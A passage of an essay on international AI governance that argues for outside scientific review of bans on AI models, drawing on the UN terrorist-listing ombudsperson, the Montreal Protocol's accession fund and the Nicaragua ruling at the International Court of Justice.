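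Outside review would address the conflict of interest in the thought experiment. A panel of scientists from other countries could examine the evidence against a model before a ban took effect or, in an emergency, within weeks afterward. Outside review can change how even a very powerful body acts. The UN Security Council used to order states to freeze the assets of people it listed as suspected terrorists, without giving them an effective way to challenge the listing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's enforcement of one such order, against a Saudi businessman named Yassin Kadi. The next year the council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list.

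The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined shared benefits with open accession. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, a kind of pressure that two AI powers might also use. China and India did not join at first. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to help poorer countries with the costs, and gave rich and poor countries equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. An AI regime could similarly offer new members access to safe models and computing power, and a vote on the limit itself.

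Replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, however, and no country's military standing depended on them. The United States and China would find it much harder to share frontier AI or to accept a vote against them. They could also ignore a ruling against them, as the United States did in 1986 when the International Court of Justice found that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. Outside review would need backing from countries whose help the two powers want, such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Those countries could make their enforcement of chip controls conditional on American and Chinese compliance with the panel's decisions.
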